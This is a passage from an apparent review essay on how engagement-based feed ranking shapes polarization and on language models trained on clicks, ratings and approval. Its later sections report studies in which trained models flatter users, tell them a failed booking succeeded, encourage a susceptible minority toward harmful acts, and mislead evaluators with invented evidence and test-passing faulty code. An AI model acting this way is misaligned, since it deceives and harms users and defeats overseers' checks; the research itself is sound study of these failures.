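Feedback and outrage could also rise together for some other reason, such as a scandal that lasts several days. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on an imitation of Twitter. Participants chose thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and people increasingly picked them. In the second, some participants earned more likes with neutral tweets, and they learned to pick those.

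People in these experiments thus learned to choose whichever kind of tweet earned likes, including calm ones. Because they were choosing between ready-made tweets and had a reason to seek likes, the experiments show that people can learn from likes, but not how much most users care about them. The researchers argue, plausibly, that a platform's ranking matters because it determines how many people see a post and can like it. They did not measure this, and neither experiment changed a platform's ranking.

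People also copy what they see. Before choosing, each participant scrolled through twelve tweets from their supposed new network. When nine of the twelve were outraged, participants' first choices favoured outraged tweets over neutral ones by about 5 to 1. When all twelve were neutral, first choices favoured neutral tweets by less than 2 to 1.

The browser-extension experiment found a similar effect on real platforms. People who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written. This is stronger evidence than the tweet histories, because what people saw was randomly assigned, and than the imitation of Twitter, because people were writing their own posts. Part of the effect may come from people having fewer insults to answer. Either way, if a ranking shows more hostile posts, people will probably write more of them, leaving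 more for it to rank.

### Ranking as a selection environment

Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking gradually changes the information available to everyone, because it rewards some messages and people who post learn what will spread. Clementson calls this a selection environment. If so, short experiments could find little change in users' opinions even if ranking did serious harm, because, like the people in Facebook's holdout, users who switch to an unranked feed still read posts by writers who have adapted to the ranked one.

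The supply of writing could change even if no writer learned anything. Suppose half the writers on a platform are angry, half are calm, and none changes style. If the angry ones get more readers and keep going while some of the calm ones get discouraged and leave, a larger share of the writing will be angry. Krueger and colleagues saw a similar process when they repeatedly replaced their worst-scoring programs with copies of the best.

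Clementson's article is a commentary and does not establish how strong this selection is. Upworthy's history suggests that the selection may also have limits. The site kept the headlines that won its tests, and its methods influenced other publishers, but its click rates fell steeply over the testing period. A headline published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click, whereas one standard deviation more negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clickbait worked best while it was new. Publication dates were not randomly assigned, so a change in the site's visitors may also have contributed to the decline. But if readers do tire of a style, ranking on clicks will favour a succession of styles instead of continually increasing one attribute.

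### Whether people simply like it

Feeds may contain these posts because people like them, and the algorithm only delivers them. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to its visitors, and they clicked more often on the negative ones.

*New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of platforms that supports this objection. Mosleh, Allen and Rand collected nearly 11 million posts from seven platforms in January 2024, all with links to news sites. They compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so that popular accounts would not distort the result. Posts linking to the least reliable sites got about 7% more engagement than posts linking to reliable ones. The pattern appeared on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order.

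In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a minimal social network of language-model agents that could post, repost and follow one another. Even without a system trained to maximise engagement, reposting and following were enough to make like-minded agents cluster together, give a few accounts most of the influence, and draw extra attention to polarized voices.

Neither study isolates human taste from the effects of ranking. Many people on Mastodon have also used ranked platforms, and the news sites they link to write headlines for readers on other platforms too. The language models were trained on human writing, presumably including some from social media, so their agents may have reproduced habits that people picked up on ranked feeds.

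A ranking algorithm could also add substantially to the 7% effect. Suppose that posts' expected engagement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that a post one standard deviation above the average gets 2.7 times the typical amount. A ranking that shows only the top 1% of posts would then make unreliable posts about 20% more likely to appear than reliable ones, or about 42% more likely if a standard deviation meant only 1.65 times the typical amount. A chronological feed would give both kinds of post the same chance. People's taste can therefore explain why a feed favors unreliable posts, while the ranking explains much of how strongly it favors them.

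Clicking also differs somewhat from liking. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar showed 203 adults mock posts, and they said they would be less likely to like, comment on or share the ones written as clickbait. They may have misjudged their own behaviour, or they might open such a post but not want to be seen sharing it. The toxicity experiment is better evidence on this point because it measured clicks and welfare in the same survey.

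To separate the algorithm's effect from human taste, researchers would have to assign a ranking to whole communities, including the people who write the posts. They could take many similar communities and, for a year, rank posts by predicted engagement in half of them and chronologically in the rest. They would then show posts from both groups to new readers in random order. The readers' clicks would measure taste, and any difference between the two groups' posts would measure how far the writers had adapted.

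Suppose 20% of posts in the chronological communities were angry, compared with 26% of posts written in the ranked communities and 35% of posts shown in their feeds. Ranking would have added 15 percentage points, six by changing what people wrote and nine by selecting which posts to show. An audit that compared the ranked feed with the posts available to it would have found only the nine points from selection. Hiding like counts in some of the communities would show how much of the adaptation depended on visible approval. If the chronological communities became as angry as the ranked ones, both in what people wrote and in what they saw, the objection would be right and the first premise of the argument from precedent would fail for anger.

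## Experiments that changed people's feeds

To test whether an angry feed makes people think worse of their political opponents, researchers randomly assign people different feeds and survey them afterwards. Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between a person's feelings toward their own political side and toward the other. People usually rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 points.

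### Turning the ranking off

In the fall of 2020, Meta let a team of outside academics and its own researchers change the feeds of consenting users. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of these users chronological feeds for three months around the presidential election and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

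On Facebook, the chronological feed cut people's exposure to uncivil content by almost half, Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. But it also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, and a chronological feed does not. Sources that shared people's politics made up 48% of the content they saw instead of 54%, and opposing sources made up 19% instead of 21%.

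None of this made a significant difference to affective polarization, how far apart people were on the issues, or what they knew about politics. The experiment did find large effects on exposure to problematic content, though some commentators concluded that algorithms have little effect on it. The first premise of the argument from precedent is about how an objective affects what people see, and a person can see twice as many insults for three months without changing their opinion of either party.

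Attitudes may have stayed the same partly because the effects cancelled out, since people on the chronological feed saw fewer insults but more untrustworthy and political content. That can't be the whole explanation, because a narrower experiment in the same project also found no change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These people saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes didn't change on any of eight measures. Political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and it's hard to change anyone's mind in the middle of a presidential campaign. Guess and colleagues also suggest that three months may have been too short, and that people with chronological feeds still read posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking.

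### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed the ordinary feed during the experiment, introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a separate set of Facebook data and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day.

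Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures could account for part of that difference. If they caused the whole 24% drop and applied from election day to the end of the experiment, which was 51 of its 91 days, the difference without them would have been about 32%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the surge of false stories around the election complicates the comparison. But it suggests that Facebook's ranked feed would have contained less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed even without the emergency measures.

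The dispute matters more for the findings on attitudes. For over half the experiment, the comparison group had an unusually cautious ranking. If Facebook's normal ranking polarizes people more than a chronological feed does, this experiment could have missed it. Bagchi and colleagues don't show that it does, since they measured how often people viewed news articles, not their opinions.

The journal *Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial by Thorp and Vinson, *Context matters in social media*. They wrote that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Courthouse News reports that Guess and colleagues published a reply alongside it. They had already acknowledged in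 their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The caveat was fair, but readers could not have known from it that the ranking had changed partway through.

Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers register their plans in advance while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows it is being studied could therefore make its feed look better for a few months.

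### Turning the ranking on

Almost everyone in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed for years. If the ranking had already influenced them, removing it for three months might not undo the effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the ranking on and turning it off, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

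The table compares people who switched feeds with people who kept their original feed. The figures are in standard deviations, and positive figures for political opinions mean a move in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
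| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on had a statistically significant effect on everything in the table except partisanship and affective polarization. Switching it off had no significant effect on anything, although that part of the study had three times as many people. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, enough to move a person from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. In concrete terms, the share of people who thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%.

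Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed showed posts by political activists 27% more often and posts by news organisations 58% less often. Some people who had just switched to the ranked feed began to follow activists they found there, nearly all of them conservative. This also changed these people's chronological feeds, which contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

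People who had been on the ranked feed before the study had presumably already found and followed such accounts. They kept following them after the researchers moved them to the chronological feed, so what they read changed less than it did for people who were seeing the ranked feed for the first time. If this is right, it also helps explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes.

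The third premise of the argument from precedent is that choosing from the slate fails to remove the attribute. Here users' choices also carried the attribute, a political tilt, into a feed with no ranking, because users had followed accounts that the ranking showed them.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The lasting effect is an inference from two groups who had chosen different feeds, because nobody in the study switched the ranking on and then off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, had more education and read more hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how much control they like to have over what they read. The data on followed accounts cover fewer than half of the participants. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from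 Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

The experiment also doesn't show why X's feed leaned to the right. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the ranking promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which happened to be conservative content in that country and year. Posts in the ranked feed did have nearly five times as many likes on average. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that such effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and their data can't separate these explanations.

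### Moving hostile posts down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it is a poor test of any one of them. It was also not the reform people inside Facebook had been proposing, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. A more precise experiment would move only the hostile posts.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed people's feeds on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. According to the science news service EurekAlert!, 1,256 people used a browser extension for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or animosity toward the other party, and the extension moved them up or down in the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two degrees warmer toward the other party on the 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two degrees colder. Because the experiment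 changed the position of only one kind of post, it shows more clearly than the Meta experiments did that hostile posts affect the people who read them. Ten days is too short to tell whether the effect would build up or wear off.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test. Their browser extension rearranged the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. A comparison group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

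- The first moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- The second also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
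- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the sample by about one percentile. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues put the long-term growth of this gap in the United States at about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. People became warmer toward the other party, cooler toward their own, and slightly more trusting of others in general. Their support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

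Two of the five rankings had a significant effect individually. One added news (0.044 standard deviations), and the other moved constructive posts up and outrage down (0.042). Moving constructive posts up without moving outrage down did not have a significant effect. This fits the idea that hostile posts cause some of the harm, but the experiment was too small to establish that any one ranking worked better than another.

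The overall result is not very secure either. It passed the usual test of statistical significance, which a result would pass by chance one time in twenty, but the researchers had registered ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one outcome would still have passed about 40% of the time. It is reassuring that all five rankings shifted the result in the same direction, but they shared a comparison group, so an unusual comparison group would have skewed all five. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The best reason to believe the result is that other experiments have found something similar. Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of about two points, and an earlier study that asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side found a shift of about one.

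### Ranking by engagement on purpose

Researchers who study X or Facebook have to compare their alternative rankings with one they can't fully inspect. On Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users, they can write every ranking themselves. William Brady, who had led the earlier studies of moral outrage on Twitter, used Bluesky to compare three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election, with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used the network. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which *Nature* published in May 2026.

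One group saw a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a second saw a chronological feed, and a third saw a "diversified" feed that gave less space to people who post constantly, showed fewer toxic posts and favoured constructive conversation. The engagement-based feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

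This supports the first premise more directly than an audit of X can, because the researchers knew what their ranking was meant to increase and there was no owner whose posts might have been secretly boosted. But their ranking was only modelled on those of large platforms, so the percentages describe their own version on a network whose members lean left. The diversified feed's low toxicity is less informative, because the researchers designed that feed to show fewer toxic posts.

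People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile toward the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. Yet over two months, they did not post, like or share differently from the other groups. Someone who doesn't realise that most users disapprove of an insult has less reason to object to it, but the experiment was too short to show whether such mistakes eventually change how people behave.

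In a laboratory experiment, the choice of posts changed people's beliefs within minutes. Jason Burton and his colleagues asked 500 Americans to vote on 72 short posts about political and social topics. They then asked 1,000 other people for their views, showed each of them three of the posts and asked again. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, people who saw posts popular with their own political side ended up with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than people who saw posts chosen in any other way. They also rated the posts they saw as more insightful, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have kept the ranking that misled people most. The experiment measured beliefs immediately after reading, so the effect may have been brief.

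### What other rankings cost in engagement

Platforms will hesitate to adopt a calmer ranking if it drives users away. The largest recorded drop in use came from switching people to a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues found that people who lost the ranked feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram, and Iyer reports that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The drop was much smaller on X, where Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations when they turned the ranking off, a difference that could be due to chance.

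The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested had even less effect on people's time. On average, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking doesn't already maximize the time people spend there. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge researchers say they don't know why the platforms differed.

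Users with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covers whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection with others, or seen something that upset them or that they considered bad for the world. The effect came mainly from the ranking that added news and the one that defied stereotypes. News can be depressing, and the posts that these rankings displaced may have come from accounts people valued. The news ranking also had the largest effect on polarization, so a platform that adopted it would be putting a social goal ahead of what its users enjoy. Researchers saw no such conflict on Bluesky, where people with the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement-based one.

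Switching every user to a chronological feed at once could affect engagement differently than switching only some. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed for all users, treating people as followers of an account if they had retweeted it the month before. The switch lowered engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average. It raised engagement in about a third of the months, so a company that tried it for one month could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

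### What experiments on individuals leave out

The measured effects are all small. Rankings designed to reduce hostility shifted feelings toward the parties by one or two points out of 100. X's ranking shifted opinions on current issues by about an eighth of a standard deviation but did not change affective polarization. By comparison, a review cited by Stray and colleagues found that one-off exercises meant to reduce polarization shift feelings by 5.4 points on average. The effects of those exercises tend to fade, whereas a platform can leave a new ranking in place indefinitely.

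All the experiments in people's real feeds changed the feeds of some users and left everyone else's as they were, which makes it hard to scale their results up to a whole society. Suppose that ranking by engagement makes people six points colder toward the other party, one point through the posts it selects for them and five through the angrier posts that everyone has learned to write. An experiment that gave some people a chronological feed would find only the one point, because both groups would still read the angrier posts, as with Facebook's holdout. It would also miss the effects of friends who pass on their anger in conversation and politicians who adapt to what spreads, for the same reason. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials rest on assumptions that social media's feedback loops may violate on the scale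 of a society.

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have larger effects if a platform adopted them. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, and this limitation is nearly certain to matter. People who become less hostile may also share hostile material less often, and writers would have a reason to produce what the new ranking rewards. These last two reasons are predictions, and writers might instead find ways to game the new ranking, as they did with earlier ones.

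Cunningham, a former economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, tries to estimate the total effect in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* He notes that the effects in Meta's three ranking experiments were below 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. After roughly allowing for everything such experiments leave out, including years of earlier exposure, he guesses that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than they would measure. If the effect on individuals were as large as 0.03 standard deviations, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between a quarter and a little over half of the growth.

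Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization, for reasons independent of the experiments. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media, and much of the rise since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan material. He adds that other countries have not seen a similar increase, though Stray and colleagues cite research that found long-term growth in some of them.

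## Language models trained on clicks, votes and approval

Training an AI model on human reactions directly changes what it writes, whereas a feed's ranking changes what people write only gradually. The reactions may come from the person who will later choose among the model's options or from someone else.

### From reactions to a reward

Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text and collect people's reactions to its answers or to similar writing. A person might compare two answers and pick the better one, give a single answer a thumbs-up, or click on an advertisement.

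Training needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the reactions. Its input is a prompt and an answer, and its output is a number, the reward. If the data are comparisons, developers usually fit the reward model to this formula, where e is about 2.72:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

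Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is 2 higher has an 88% chance.

Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

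Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to any given trait. They start from a known result about what the training would produce if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer is proportional to old probability × e^(pressure × reward)

Pressure means how strongly training favours high reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose a user planning a trip mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The original model plays along 30% of the time and corrects the mistake the other 70%. If playing along earns 1 more unit of reward than correcting the mistake, training raises the rate of playing along to 54% at a pressure of 1 and to 76% at a pressure of 2.

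Playing along is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they conflict with the facts or good judgement. But the proof covers any trait, including one nobody has named. Training makes a trait more common if answers with the trait have a higher average value of e^(pressure × reward) than answers without it. The bias in the reward comes from the people who reacted or from errors in predicting their reactions, not from the training. Training has little effect on a trait that the original model almost never shows.

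Average reward can be a poor guide to which answers will become more common after training. Suppose corrections always earn a reward of 1, while answers that play along earn 4 one time in twenty, perhaps because those answers are unusually charming, and 0 otherwise. Playing along earns only 0.2 on average. If the original model does each half the time, training at a pressure of 0.5 reduces playing along to 44% of answers, but a pressure of 1 raises it to 58% and a pressure of 2 to 95%. A developer who trained lightly and checked the result would wrongly conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

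Shapira and colleagues also tested several models and datasets, in some cases deliberately adding a bias to the reward. They found that rewards often differed between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them, and that this difference predicted which way the model's behaviour would move.

### When other people supply the clicks

In advertising, one person chooses the text and other people react to it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to suggest new wordings for ads. An advertiser enters a text and gets several variations, which they can use, edit or ignore, or they can ask for more. They can run up to five versions of an ad, and Facebook then favours those that perform best.

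The reward was based on clicks by Facebook's users. Advertisers had long tested several hand-written texts with the same image and target audience, so Meta could attribute differences in clicks to the text. It built about 7 million pairs from these tests and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the preferred one. The reward model trained on these pairs correctly predicted the preferred text in only about 57% of new pairs. During reinforcement learning, the language model tended to write overly long texts, so the engineers added a penalty for length. When training ran too long, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, and the engineers went back to an earlier version of the model.

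For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was 6.7% higher for those with AdLlama, at about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from just under 1% to about 13%. The click rate covers all the ads an advertiser created to prompt some action, including any without AI-written text, so the effect on the AI-written texts alone could be larger.

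Some of the gain may come from having more variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8) for about the same number of ads. Because Facebook favours the best-performing version, having more versions to choose from could raise the click rate even if AdLlama's texts were no better on average.

Advertisers selected the texts, but their choices did not affect the reward. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future versions could account for how likely advertisers are to pick a text. The texts that advertisers picked evidently still had whatever attracted more clicks. That is unsurprising, since advertisers want clicks, although they would struggle to tell which of two texts would get more by reading them.

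The paper doesn't measure how AdLlama's wording differed from the other model's, so we don't know what else the training changed. The texts may have become clearer, more urgent or more exaggerated. In Upworthy's tests, negative words in headlines drew slightly more clicks, but readers may react differently to advertisements. AdLlama is therefore good evidence that training on clicks can teach a model to write text that attracts more clicks, but it doesn't show that the training added an attribute the advertisers would have rejected.

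### What changed when models competed for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did measure such changes, using simulated audiences. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different biographies, each of whom chose a message. The researchers trained the writing model to imitate the winning messages. In one version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

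After this second kind of training, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the share of messages in which it found a problem.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
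| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Most of the problems became more common, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper reports these changes mainly as percentages of the original rates, which makes them look larger. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Its disinformation in elections rose by 27%, or about 16 more of the 1,024 statements tested, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's gain of 4.9 points in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that Qwen showed after the other kind of training.

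El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, education, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again in both models. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The increases in misrepresentation and populism are therefore more reliable than the other results, at least in direction.

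A simulated audience is also easier to fool than a real one in some ways. GPT-4o-mini saw only the two messages, so it could not check claims against a source, whereas real people might know the product or look it up. A language model may also prefer text in a style like its own. However, in 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product description to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did.

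That test measured which description people preferred, not whether they noticed false claims. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the original listing did not mention silicone. A shopper can't tell from the description that the model made up the material, so the fabrication is a hidden attribute. Letting shoppers choose between two descriptions would not remove it, and a shopper who likes specific details might choose the false description because of them.

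### Training on the user's own approval

A chatbot's users often supply both the reactions and the final choice. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the hearts that people can add to replies from Meta's chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

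A reward model predicted how likely a response was to receive a heart, and the researchers combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, each trained with a different weight on the heart score.

| | No weight on hearts | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
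| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest increase was 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, but the training affected many replies that never got a heart. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly.

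The goodbyes probably arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Replies with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned to associate the word with hearts, and the language model began to end conversations early. A user could see each goodbye but could not know that goodbyes had become four times as common. Han and colleagues found the increase by reading replies and counting words, and they concede that these methods could miss subtler changes.

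OpenAI had a similar problem that year with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In late April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. In the same statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

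OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and training data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

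This was an early assessment by the company responsible. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy figures from before and after the update, or results for a version without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's admission that its testing failed is more informative. The standard test results looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well.

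OpenAI also uses thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, in its live trials, so it was using the same signal to train the model and to help decide whether the training had worked. If users tend to reward flattery, flattery can register as an improvement in such a trial. The problem may have been easier to notice after release because the change was sudden, and users could compare the model with the one they had used a few days earlier.

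In more recent data, users still seem to reward some answers that may mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Roughly one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the model validated what the user already believed. Conversations that risked distorting people's judgement got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

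This does not prove that the misleading answers caused the high ratings, because people in emotional conversations may rate any sympathetic reply generously. Shapira and colleagues' result concerns different answers to the same prompt, which this study did not compare. But a reward model trained on raw ratings could learn to score certain wording highly when the user's mood caused the high ratings, much as the word "bye" became associated with hearts.

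The study also found that some users regretted accepting what the model wrote. In about one conversation in 5,500, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message the model had drafted and then saying it did not sound like them. These users had read the draft and chosen to send it. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could count only users who came back and said they regretted it. Most users who had come to believe something false kept believing it, so they would have had no reason to regret a thumbs-up.

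### Singling out susceptible users

A reward can also depend on who gives it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small Llama model from that year. Other language models played users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier simulated recommenders that shifted users' tastes.

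When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. It told users that a failed booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and rated good news more highly. It also encouraged users to act on harmful wishes, such as using drugs.

The researchers then had most users in the therapy conversations reward sound advice and only a minority reward encouragement. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the susceptible minority and giving the others appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. At that rate, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users, and would probably see only one or two. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

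Personalised feeds raise a similar difficulty, since one user's feed is poor evidence of what the system shows another. If an AI model adapted its business plans to each client in this way, a cautious client could get sound plans without knowing that a more trusting client was getting flattery.

The experiment made susceptible users easy to identify because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real users seldom provide such clear clues, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might have more of them. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. The simulation shows that this training method can produce selective behaviour when ratings and clues are suitable, but not how often real ratings meet those conditions.

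### Errors that evaluators miss

People can approve wrong answers even when they are trying to reward correct ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, with a bonus for accuracy. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

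Evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

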